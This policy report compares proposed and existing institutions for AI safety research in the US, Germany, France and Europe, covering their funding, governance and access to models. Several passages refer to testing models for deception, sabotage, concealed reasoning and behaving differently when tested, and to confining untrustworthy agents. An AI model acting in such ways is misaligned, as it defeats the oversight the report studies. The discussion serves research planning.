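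The plan for CAISI+ is the more explicit of the two about alignment. The centre would test models for deception and power-seeking, and fund research on alignment and control. It would also have an emergency role, and its director could warn the president directly. Five-year authorisation by Congress would give it some stability, and the National Academies would review its scientific rigour after three years. The proposal asks the White House to study whether the centre needs new legal powers, such as a right to demand evidence after an accident.

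The National AI Laboratory would study interpretability, robustness and control as part of a broader programme on standards, security and trade. Its agenda would follow a principle from an expert panel at the Institute for Defense Analyses that sponsors should set only "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how". For example, the Commerce Department might ask whether an AI agent stays within its permissions when it handles export licences, and the laboratory's staff would decide whether to watch the agent's behaviour, study its internal activity or prove limits on what it can do.

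This protects a researcher's choice of methods better than their choice of questions. The Federation wants staff to suggest new topics, but contracts from the department and NIST would determine the laboratory's priorities. Someone working on the theory of debate would need an official to agree that the theory might solve a problem the government has.

The sponsor would also have mixed motives. The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, and the Federation presents the laboratory as a way to help. The public would benefit from learning that a leading American model has hidden objectives, but the finding would be awkward for those selling the model abroad. The conflict-of-interest rules cover the operator but not the sponsoring department, whose conflict also affects the existing centre.

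The two plans also depend on each other. The Federation names the centre to judge the laboratory's work, but a centre with $10 million a year would find it hard to assess a laboratory with $130 million. It therefore seems better to enlarge the centre first. The expansion could begin with existing staff and agreements, and the government would then be better able to supervise a contractor later.

NIST has already started two contractor-run AI centres on other subjects. In December 2025 it chose MITRE to run one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to MITRE (2025).

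### The energy laboratories and secret tests

Some safety tests require classified information. To test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester must compare its answers with the correct ones, and even the choice of questions could reveal which steps are difficult. The Department of Energy's laboratories, which are mostly FFRDCs, have the cleared scientists, data and secure computers for this. The centre leads only unclassified tests, but its tasks include working with the department on methods and evaluations.

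Safety testing is a small part of what these laboratories do with AI. The Federation says the AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley is mainly meant to speed up scientific discovery. The Genesis Mission, a government programme launched in November 2025, has the same purpose and brings the laboratories together with companies, universities and 15 federal agencies, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Testing a model on nuclear topics also measures what it knows rather than how it tends to behave.

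CAISI+ would borrow the department's classified computers within its first six months. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the plan, adds that some top-secret work could not originate in the Commerce Department. The enlarged centre would therefore depend on other departments for some of its most sensitive tests.

Secrecy makes such tests possible, but it removes most of the ways outsiders could find a mistake. A public statement that a model passed does not show whether the questions were too easy or whether the testers tried hard enough to get past its refusals. The outsiders who corrected the debate theorem could not have corrected it if the proof had been classified.

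A second laboratory with security-cleared staff could repeat a secret test without seeing the first result. The government could then publish the number of questions, the margin of error and whether the two laboratories agreed. Both laboratories could also run the same procedure on a harmless subject and publish everything. The secret test might then deserve a 2 for rigour, but the public would have to trust that the second laboratory was free to disagree.

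IAPS reports that the plan for CAISI+ would exempt sensitive commercial information from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. Developers would probably share more if rivals could not request their documents. But a company might call an embarrassing result commercially sensitive. A fairer exemption would cover model details and trade secrets, but not the fact that a model failed.

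Secret work would also make the National AI Laboratory less attractive to researchers, whom the Federation hopes to recruit by offering the freedom to publish. The Federation expects much of the security work to be possible without classified information. The laboratory could keep its classified group small and separate, so that theorists and interpretability researchers would not need permission to submit papers.

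### AI Forge, the university route

AI Forge takes a more open approach, although its aim is national security. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it on 1 June 2026 with the centre's help. DARPA funds risky research for the military, and the NSF is the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's founding report, argues that companies neglect some military problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

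The programme covers interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA defines control as building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent. This is broader than AISI's definition and includes most of what AISI calls alignment. The report distinguishes two causes of failure. A developer may set a training goal that does not capture what people want, or a model may learn something that works in training but fails in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise when they are unsure and stop to ask a person.

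Several of its other problems are also familiar from alignment research:

- tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without seeing inside the model;
- confining an agent on the assumption that it may not be trustworthy, without a delay to check every action;
- testing agents that can recognise a test and behave differently;
- judging scientific results from AI systems that know more than the experts.

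AI debate was designed for problems like the last of these, so DARPA has created a possible use for a theory that had no obvious user. AISI's test of safety sabotage would fit the third.

Companies and officials played a large part in choosing the problems. DARPA says the report draws on a January 2026 workshop where eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies reached a consensus. It does not list universities among the participants. The sponsors plan to update the problems every six months. This keeps them current, but a theorist's topic could become out of date before a proof is finished.

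A university can submit one five-page proposal on one problem in each round. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's own website, the non-profit Riverside Research passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to present their ideas and then chooses the winners. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

The limit of one proposal per institution keeps selection manageable, since the forum's 129 institutions could submit at most 129 proposals, far fewer than the UK's Alignment Project received. But a university with ten strong alignment groups would have to turn down nine of them itself, and its administrators may choose a famous professor's proposal over a better one.

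The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads. If a university adds 50 per cent to direct costs for overheads, $1 million remains for salaries and travel. That would pay for a much larger team than a Canadian Catalyst Grant would, and teams request computing and model credits separately. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that DARPA expected projects of about $750,000 to $3 million or more. The one-year limit suits building a tool better than proving a theorem, even though DARPA calls the programme's research foundational.

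DARPA promises access to frontier models, but the first round provides it through the cloud. The first problem on DARPA's interpretability list is to examine the internal causes of a model's decision, which credits for a company's model would not normally let a team do. Teams that choose this problem may have to use open-weight models unless companies offer more access.

AI Forge's publication rules make outside checking easier than those at a classified laboratory. Teams do fundamental research and should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so other groups can test and reuse their code. But only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs approval before the presentation stage. Crowcroft feared that a defence focus would exclude many of the Turing's researchers. AI Forge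 does admit foreign researchers, but some of the people best able to lead an alignment project will not qualify to do so.

GovSignals lists no active projects or published results yet, so there is nothing to evaluate. New rounds should open about every six months, and unsuccessful teams can apply again with a revised idea. Staff at FFRDCs and other national laboratories cannot take part, even as partners. If the government built the National AI Laboratory, the present rules would bar its researchers from joining a university team, so the two groups would need another way to work together.

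## Germany's AI Security Institute: a design still being settled

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute to study the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. The council is a cabinet committee under the chancellor. The government set it up in August 2025 to coordinate security policy across departments, according to the Federal Chancellery's *The National Security Council*. The new institute, usually called DE-AISI, will follow the British model of a central laboratory that advises the government but does not regulate companies.

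At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Germany had promised to support such institutes, but the risk of hacking made the matter urgent. Germans were debating whether criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the country's banks. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted world-leading experts who could test models like Mythos quickly. When a reporter asked the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, a week later about the American block on access to Anthropic's models, he said that countries unable to help shape the technology could soon find themselves "among the victims" (dpa's *Minister*, 2026).

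### What the government has decided

The fullest account of the plans is *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. It describes two phases. In the first, the institute is not a separate legal entity and draws on staff and equipment at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The BSI covers security and the network agency covers safety.

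This small core was working by early August, and the government announced it with little ceremony on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In the second phase the institute is supposed to grow and cover more subjects. It will study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and pass security findings to businesses and civil society.

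At the end of October, the government told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

| | Decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A virtual institute based on two agencies | The permanent form |
| Host city | Berlin for the first phase | The second phase |
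| Budget | No long-term figure | Outside proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year |
| Pay | No long-term staffing plan | Whether the institute may exceed public-sector pay |
| Supervision | The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly | Which ministry will lead |
| The two agencies | They form the core of the first phase | How far the institute will separate from them |
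| Powers | No regulatory powers | What happens after a serious finding |

The choice of Berlin disappointed several other contenders, including Bavaria, which had campaigned for Munich, and the Saarland, which had offered to help with the rent in Saarbrücken. The Saarland's economy minister intends to try again in the second phase. Pralle and colleagues prefer to keep the institute in Berlin because its staff will have to brief ministries at short notice and sometimes discuss classified material.

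Germany also argued over where to put the cybersecurity research agency that its government founded in Halle in 2020. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry association, complained that the debate had gone on too long. Such delays can make it harder to recruit from abroad, since a scientist in London is unlikely to accept a job in Germany without knowing which city it will be in.

### Frontier threats or wider harms

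Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies, proposes in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the institute study four threats from frontier models: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and mass manipulation. The institute would not cover workers' rights, consumer and data protection, or AI ethics, which Bitkom says other bodies already handle competently.

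Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to have a much wider remit. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), this remit would cover ethics, privacy and human oversight, as well as AI systems used by employers, hospitals, public offices and the police.

Both sides have something to gain. Bitkom's members sell AI products and may not want another public body examining them, while a wide remit could bring money to the kind of research DFKI does. But the two remits would also produce quite different laboratories.

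| | Bitkom's remit | DFKI researchers' remit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Security engineers, machine-learning researchers, weapons specialists | Also statisticians, social scientists, lawyers, clinicians |
| Methods | Attacks on simulated networks, tests for sabotage, study of models' internal activity | Also audits of systems in use, field studies, interviews |
| Access | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, sometimes weights | Also products in use and the records of the organisations using them |

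To test whether a new model could break into an electricity company, the institute would build a copy of the company's network, get a version of the model without safeguards, and run the attack many times. This test would depend almost entirely on the developer's cooperation. To test whether an AI assistant in a job centre gives worse advice to people with foreign names, the institute could submit pairs of cases that differ only in the name, then compare the advice with what caseworkers did. The job centre controls the system and the records, so Washington could not stop this study by withholding an unreleased model, though the researchers would need legal permission to use personal data.

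The wider remit would also spread the staff thinly. By Bitkom's figures, AISI employs over 250 people on about €76 million a year, or roughly €300,000 per person. At that rate, €75 million would pay for 250 people in Germany. An equal split would give each of Bitkom's four subjects about 62 people, or about 23 if the institute added the seven subjects that the DFKI researchers want.

The two lists overlap more than either side suggests. Mass manipulation is a social harm, and AISI's persuasion study needed social scientists and nearly 77,000 participants. Human oversight, which is on the DFKI researchers' list, also matters for alignment. If caseworkers approve whatever an assistant recommends, a safeguard that relies on human approval will probably fail in an AI company too.

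Bitkom's remit still looks better for alignment research. It names loss of control, and one of the institute's main tasks would be to develop ways of making advanced systems safer and easier to control. Canada's broad Catalyst Grants produced only a few projects clearly about alignment. The danger in Germany is that the remit narrows further, to cybersecurity. The National Security Council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, and KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, wants an institute to prepare the country for AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut*, 2026). A founding document that names loss of control would protect alignment research better than one that refers only to security in general.

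The government also has to decide which models the institute should cover. Pralle and colleagues would include more than the general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act classes as a systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They accept that too wide a definition could overload the institute.

### A company owned by the state

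Pralle and colleagues favour turning the institute into a limited company (GmbH) owned solely by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky technology projects and has had its own law since 2023.

The main attraction of SPRIND's model is its freedom over pay. German law normally bars bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND can decide for itself to exceed that limit when it has compelling reasons. An AI institute would need similar freedom because pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 per cent since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite.

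SPRIND can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal money into later years. If the institute had €75 million a year on the same terms, it could keep €22.5 million for the following year. If a shipment of chips were delayed, it would then not have to spend the money on something less useful in December.

A GmbH would get these freedoms only if parliament passed a law, as it did for SPRIND. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could have the same arrangements. Bitkom suggests that the cabinet set up the company first and that parliament then pass a law on pay and classified information. That would be quicker, but the institute might have to recruit its first director before it could promise a competitive salary.

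Bitkom's budget plan has a similar problem. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years, to be released only as the institute hires leading experts. This would stop the institute from filling posts with whoever is available, but a leading expert will want the funding secured before resigning from a good job. The government could avoid the deadlock by guaranteeing the director a fixed sum on appointment and releasing the rest as the team grows.

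A state-owned company is also less independent than it sounds, because the government would appoint the executive director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues see these powers as a way to keep the institute democratically accountable, which is reasonable for its budget and general mission. The same powers would be harmful if a minister used them to delay a paper. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a proposal from a German centre for AI risks, calls for an independent scientific institute. The company's articles of association could partly protect that independence by ruling out instructions about results and publication.

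### Sharing a home with the regulators

The institute has no regulatory powers, but it started inside two agencies that do. The Federal Network Agency became Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act in July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

Pralle and colleagues explain how this could put off developers. If a company lets the institute test an unreleased model and the testers find a weakness, the network agency could learn of it and ask the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, to use its powers against the company. A company that expects this may refuse the test. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, without confidential information about particular developers.

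Bitkom expects scientific excellence to give a German institute access to companies' models, because it believes companies share unreleased models with AISI to benefit from its skill. That was a fair reading of the evidence in June, but in September AISI lost access to new American models even though its researchers were as good as before. A German institute with a shorter record can expect at least as much difficulty getting access.

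Wählisch asks which authority could demand a repair once the institute has found a problem, when the BSI, the network agency or the European AI Office must become involved, and when the public should be told. Involving a regulator in this way conflicts with the advice of Pralle and colleagues, since a regulator that receives only general findings cannot act on a problem in one company's model.

A disclosure rule that everyone knows before companies share anything could reduce the conflict. The institute would keep developers' information confidential unless it found a serious danger and the company failed to deal with it by an agreed date. It would then have to inform the responsible authority. Some companies would still stay away.

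### Judging the institute by what others do

Wählisch argues that the institute's public value will depend greatly on how well it turns expertise into impact, and warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, it could produce impressive research "that leads to zero changes".

A ministry could judge an institute's evaluations by how many serious findings led a company to repair a model or an agency to change its defences. Germany's technical inspection companies could also use the institute's tests to inspect products. Their association, the TÜV-Verband, wants the institute to connect research closely with practice.

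But action depends partly on people the institute does not control. The institute gets no credit for a correct warning about a dangerous model if a minister ignores it, yet it gets credit for reporting a flaw that does not exist if a company tries to repair it. A careful test that finds nothing wrong may also lead to no visible change, even though it helped someone decide to go ahead. The relevance scale used here avoids some of these problems because a result can score 2 even if nobody acts on it. A report of a nonexistent flaw would also score lower for rigour, which is rated separately.

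Counting actions would also affect which problems the institute worked on. Companies fix small flaws most readily, so a director who needs a good number for the annual report would be tempted to look for those.

Foundational work would suffer most. One team might find 20 weaknesses a year, most of which companies fix, while another spends four years on a method for detecting models that hide their sabotage. The second team would score nothing in its first three annual reviews, and the ministry may well move its staff to the first team before the method is ready. The work on AI debate would have faced the same risk.

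Wählisch also asks for stable funding, transparent research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings, but does not propose a numerical target. Those conditions would give foundational work some protection, but the institute would still need a way to judge it. It could require the team on each long project to name the future decision their work might inform and the assumption they are trying to settle. Every two or three years, outside experts could then check whether the team had proved or disproved anything about that assumption, and whether other researchers had tested the result. A theorist who showed that a promising method cannot work would pass, even if no product changed as a result.

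The government could publish a reply to each serious evaluation finding within, say, 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Readers could then tell whether the institute had found nothing useful or the government had failed to act on its findings.

### France links four existing bodies

France had faced the same choice and decided against founding a separate organisation. In January 2025 its government linked four existing bodies as INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure, without giving it a legal personality of its own. The members are:

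- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing;
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

This saved a great deal of time because the four bodies already had staff, buildings and contacts, and nobody had to write a new pay law or choose a city. The bodies also bring different skills. If ANSSI worries that an AI agent could be turned against a company, Inria can study why the agent obeys an attacker, and LNE can work out how to measure the weakness reliably.

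The weakness of a network like this is that its members have other work to do. An AI company may have to agree terms with several organisations before it shares a model, and a body with no staff of its own cannot offer a famous researcher a special salary. In an emergency, someone has to persuade four directors to release staff.

Germany's first phase resembles the French arrangement more than the British one, though it has two members where France has four. The important difference for alignment is that France included a research institute, Inria, whose scientists can work on a question for years. The BSI and the network agency exist mainly to protect systems and enforce rules. If Germany stops at its first phase, it will have people who can assess a model but no obvious institution for foundational research.

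Germany could borrow this part of the French design without giving up a central laboratory. A small institute in Berlin could employ the people who test frontier models, while research centres elsewhere took on projects under multi-year agreements. Saarbrücken alone has DFKI, the CISPA centre for information security and two Max Planck institutes. Some of these centres could also study AI in hospitals and job centres, which would meet part of the DFKI researchers' demand without overloading the staff in Berlin. But the research centres should not control the board that divides the money, or Germany could repeat the Alan Turing Institute's mistake.

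## Proposals for an international laboratory and for a small endowed institute

Britain, France and Germany each have a national institute that must ask foreign companies for access to their models. Some researchers have proposed an international laboratory, large enough to bargain with the companies or to train models of its own. Scott Wallsten, who heads a Washington think tank, has instead proposed a small institute, funded by a permanent endowment, that would study questions that do not require access to the companies' models.

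### Working where companies build the models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. The project would recruit leading experts to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. It would have its own computers and engineers, and get access to models through agreements with leading developers. Ho and colleagues argue that safety research may get too little money because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. A joint project could collect contributions from many countries and companies.

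The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, which would then have less expertise when deciding on a release. People who work beside a model's developers learn how its training went. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, relied on reading the internal activity of an unreleased model. Working beside developers matters less for theory, since university researchers found and repaired the error in the debate theorem. Five of the paper's eleven authors also worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including one as a contractor. They knew the benefits of working beside developers first-hand, and their employers had an interest in keeping safety staff.

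Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers a second post or an advisory role at the project. A researcher might, for example, work three days a week for a developer and two for the project. The project would gain someone who knows how companies train frontier models, and the company would keep its expert. But the Alan Turing Institute's part-time fellows had good reason to put their universities first. Company researchers may have even more reason to put their employer first, because an AI company can offer much higher pay as well as shares.

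Confidentiality is a harder problem. If the researcher learns on Monday that an unreleased model sometimes conceals its reasoning, the company may forbid them to mention it at the project on Thursday. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator, shows that an employee who misjudges what they may share could lose their job. Dual appointments would therefore suit work on methods that every company could use, such as better ways to monitor AI agents. They would be a poor fit for assessing a particular company's model, also because nobody should assess their own employer.

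### Matching access to the research

The other difficulty is that companies may refuse adequate access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, use its answers to imitate it, or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing sensitive information between teams, and matching access to the type of research. Evaluators could query a model that stays on the company's computers. Interpretability researchers would need weights, but perhaps only those of older models.

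The needs behind this division have changed. Researchers can now develop interpretability methods on open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so they hardly need a company's old models. But evaluators need more access than they did in 2023, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Settling a dispute like the one between AISI and Anthropic over the July cyber test may require the newest weights, which companies guard most closely.

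As a compromise, the project could develop a method on an open-weight model and then send staff to the company to run it on the new model. The project would receive the measurements but never hold the weights. Its staff would still need enough access to confirm that they were examining the version the company planned to release.

Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to be among the project's leaders. Three years later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. An international laboratory could sign good agreements with the companies and still lose access to their models in the same way. Limiting membership to countries that the American government trusts might help, but it would probably exclude China, whose companies build the strongest open-weight models.

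### The plan for a European CERN for AI

A laboratory that trained its own models could study them without anyone's permission. The most detailed plan for one is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would also develop applications and hardware, and estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

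At least 25 per cent of the spending on computing and staff would go to foundational programmes, such as interpretability and systems with mathematical limits on their outputs. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that money would otherwise shift towards work that produces quick results. A quarter of the lower estimate is about €2.5 billion a year, more than 30 times AISI's reported annual funding. Some of the €2.5 billion would pay for work only loosely related to alignment, such as making models invent fewer facts.

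The plan borrows its programme directors from DARPA. A director with an idea for detecting hidden aims in AI models, for example, would spend three months turning it into a programme plan, advised by a panel of outside experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved it, the director could pay university groups, work with companies and change course without asking a committee each time. Outsiders would review progress at agreed points, and the programme would end after five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about one programme in ten reached its goal. They accept that it is too early to judge the British and German agencies that have copied DARPA.

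Where people worked would depend on how sensitive their programme was. Directors of less sensitive programmes could fund groups across Europe, so several countries would benefit without arguing over one site. Sensitive programmes, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, would almost always use the laboratory's own staff, often in secure premises. The founding members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. Countries that joined later at a lower level of membership would see only the less sensitive work.

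A board of government representatives would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about building and releasing models. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had paid. Companies could advise but not vote. One expert board would audit whether the laboratory kept to its mission and publish part of the results, and another would check its safety and security rules.

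The government board would stay out of daily decisions, partly because its members might otherwise favour projects that helped their own industries. This is better than the arrangement at the Turing, where the universities that received grants also sat on the board. Some pressure would remain, because a country that paid a tenth of the cost and won little of the research would complain to the director, and its representative could help to replace him or her.

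Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a type of EU public-private partnership that can set its own pay. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputing, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But they also cite EU auditors, who reported that EuroHPC had struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 staff. An AI laboratory could open just as quickly but then take years to recruit researchers.

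### What Europe has done since

Europe has started to build computing centres, a support network for scientists and a research laboratory, but as separate projects. The EU opened a call for seven large computing centres in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* put their cost at about €30 billion, close to CFG's estimate for a whole laboratory.

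In October the Commission launched a pledge scheme called RAISE to help scientists in all fields use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia among the first contributors. Pledges can include access to advanced models, but the companies choose what to give. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes the scheme's website as a single place to find people, data and computing power.

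The nearest thing to a European CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announces an open, non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The laboratory will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

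The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Petropoulos and colleagues reported in early 2025 that companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The new laboratory could do a great deal of research with its share, but it would struggle to keep up with the leading developers by training larger models.

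The governments hope to keep AI talent in Europe, reduce dependence on foreign technology and create new companies. A safety team would have to compete with work on those aims for staff and computing time. The founders could still adopt CFG's 25 per cent rule before the laboratory opens, when it would not take money from any existing programme.

### What a laboratory learns from its own models

A laboratory that owns a model can run experiments that ordinary access does not allow. If the model flatters users, for example, the laboratory can remove one group of documents from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the flattery disappears. It could also train a model to hide an aim and ask a second team to identify that aim. If it published the data as well as the weights, other groups could repeat the experiments in full.

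| Question | Open-weight model | Laboratory's own model | Company's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a new method find a hidden aim? | Yes, on that model | Yes, on that model | Yes, with the weights |
| Which part of the training caused a habit? | Rarely, without the training data | Yes, by training again | Only with the company's help |
| Is the company's next model safe? | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Some evidence |

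A public laboratory's own models therefore give researchers the access they need to study how training shapes behaviour, but they do not help a government find out whether Anthropic's next model will sabotage safety research. Many training experiments also work on small models, so they do not require €30 billion.

A frontier-sized laboratory makes sense if important failures appear only in the most capable models. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body with such models could give experts a head start in studying threats from other systems. This would work only if the body's models were at least as capable as the companies' models. The body would also need to protect its models from theft, since a thief could misuse a publicly owned model as easily as a private one.

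### A public developer's incentives

Under CFG's plan, the laboratory would at first publish its models openly. If a model became too dangerous to publish, the laboratory could license the weights to approved companies in return for research funding. For the most dangerous models, it could set up a product team and sell access itself, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. These sales might bring in more than the laboratory's programmes cost.

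If an audit found signs of deception a month before such a launch, the director would have many of the same reasons as a company's chief executive to call the finding minor. The partners would have paid, the member governments would have promised their voters economic benefits, and a rival might be about to release something better. Non-profit status may not prevent these pressures, since OpenAI also began as a non-profit and later took outside investment.

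Written safety rules can weaken under the same pressure. Petropoulos and colleagues would base the laboratory's rules on those of the leading companies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a firm commitment not to train models above certain levels of ability without proven safeguards, and cited competition as one reason.

A public laboratory would have some advantages over a company. It would have no shareholders, its governments could pay for a delay, and CFG's plan includes protection for whistleblowers. But the governments that want the models to succeed would also appoint or approve the members of both expert boards. An outside body such as AISI should therefore test the laboratory's models and have the right to publish its findings. The laboratory could also train models only for research. It would lose the licensing income, and probably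 some political support, but its staff would not face pressure to release a model.

### Fourteen scholars and no frontier models

Wallsten designed his institute for research on AI governance, the rules, incentives and agreements that shape how people develop AI. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he compares it to the RAND Corporation, where researchers worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without needing enriched uranium. In the same way, his scholars could study whether tracking chips and electricity use would be enough to verify compliance with an international agreement, or whether companies' safety policies change the companies' behaviour.

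The institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, who would choose their own projects within a set of shared questions. Another 20 to 30 people would visit each year for three to six months, so a professor could take part without giving up a permanent job. Wallsten would put the institute far from Washington or Brussels to keep politicians at a distance.

It would cost about $11.6 million a year, of which $4.8 million would pay for research. Computing, datasets and library access would together get $300,000, too little to support two projects for a full year at the computing limit of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

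Wallsten argues that big shared facilities invite disputes over location, funding and control. Germany has had such a dispute over the site of a much smaller institute. Wallsten also considers government institutes politically fragile and says that the American one was "dismantled and repurposed". This is too strong, because the institute kept testing models under its new names, although officials changed its priorities.

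### How far an endowment protects researchers

An endowment is money that an institution invests so that it can spend the returns. Wallsten suggests that AI companies give $250 million to an irrevocable trust, so they could never take the money back. Donors would have no seats on the board and no veto over research. Spending 5 per cent a year would provide $12.5 million, slightly more than the institute needs.

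This would be better protection than any of the national institutes has. AISI depends on ministers, and the Turing had a five-year settlement that a minister allegedly threatened to reopen. As Wallsten acknowledges, the founders would still have influence when they chose the first trustees and defined the mission. Donors could also regain influence if the money ran short. If investments earned only 5 per cent and prices rose by 2 per cent a year, then after ten years the $12.5 million would buy what about $10.3 million buys today.

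Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, shows the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust and added $150 million in 2022. It cannot take the money back, but the board has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it hopes for a third payment.

Wallsten's budget is more cautious than his main proposal. It assumes no endowment income, and he suggests combining donations, government grants and membership fees with a smaller fund. A $50 million endowment would provide $2.5 million a year, so the institute would have to raise about $9 million more, partly from companies and governments it studies. The Santa Fe Institute, the independent research centre he takes as a model, hoped for a $300 million endowment. Forty years later, it has a budget of $9–11 million and recurring deficits.

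Permanent funding can also protect an institute that has stopped being useful. Wallsten therefore proposes that the founders revise or abandon the design if the institute's research has not informed any decisions after five years. Outsiders with no stake in the institute would review it. But he says that the basic theory could take a decade or more, and that RAND's took about fifteen years. A theorist might fail the test simply because it came too early. The trust's rules would also have to specify who can close the institute and where the money would then go.

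### Wallsten's objections to his own plan

In a section on why he might be wrong, Wallsten acknowledges that regulation can entrench large companies and that controlling the development of AI may be impossible without controlling much of the digital economy. He replies that someone has to find out when rules help and when they harm, and that his institute could conclude that some risks need no new rules. His reply is fair, but an institute founded to study governance may be slow to decide that less governance is needed.

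A more serious objection is that governments could adapt the institutions they already have, for example by inspecting AI developers as aviation authorities inspect airlines. If so, he concedes, the money would be better spent on carrying out known designs well. But he believes nobody yet understands competition in AI well enough to know which designs to copy. The objection still has force, because aviation-style testing already produces evidence and a new theory might take ten years.

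Other critics would prefer several specialised bodies to a single centre. Wallsten answers that such bodies need shared concepts to work together, and that the field has too few experts to start with more than one institute. He also considers whether AI governance is too vague a problem for this approach. He replies that $12 million a year is a small loss if the institute proves unnecessary, while lacking the right ideas in a crisis could lead to far greater losses. That argument could justify almost any cheap institute, so it does not show that this one is the best use of the money.

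### Alignment research without special access

Some alignment research would fit such an institute well. The theory of AI debate needs mathematicians and time, and its proofs can be checked anywhere. Economists could continue the work of Bergemann, Koh and Morris on models that hide their abilities. Statisticians could develop ways to estimate rare failures, and other scholars could look for gaps in the safety arguments that companies publish.

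With a larger computing budget, the institute could also test interpretability methods on open-weight models. It could not check an unreleased model for sabotage or find out why a company's training had produced undesirable behaviour. An endowment would prevent a company from withdrawing its money, but the company could still refuse to give the institute access to its models.

The main scientific risk is isolation from experimental work. The debate theorem assumes ideal play, and theorists who never watch a model being trained may not notice which of their assumptions fail in practice. Wallsten's visitor programme could help if it brought in people who run experiments at AISI or the companies. A three-month visit would be long enough to test one assumption of a proof on an open-weight model, and the visitor could then repeat the test on a newer model after returning to work.

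## Studies of research organisations in other sciences

Wallsten wants to give scholars secure funding and a free choice of topic, in the hope that they will have better ideas. Alignment institutes are too new to test this, but economists and sociologists have studied how funding and organisation affect research in older fields.

### Five-year appointments for life scientists

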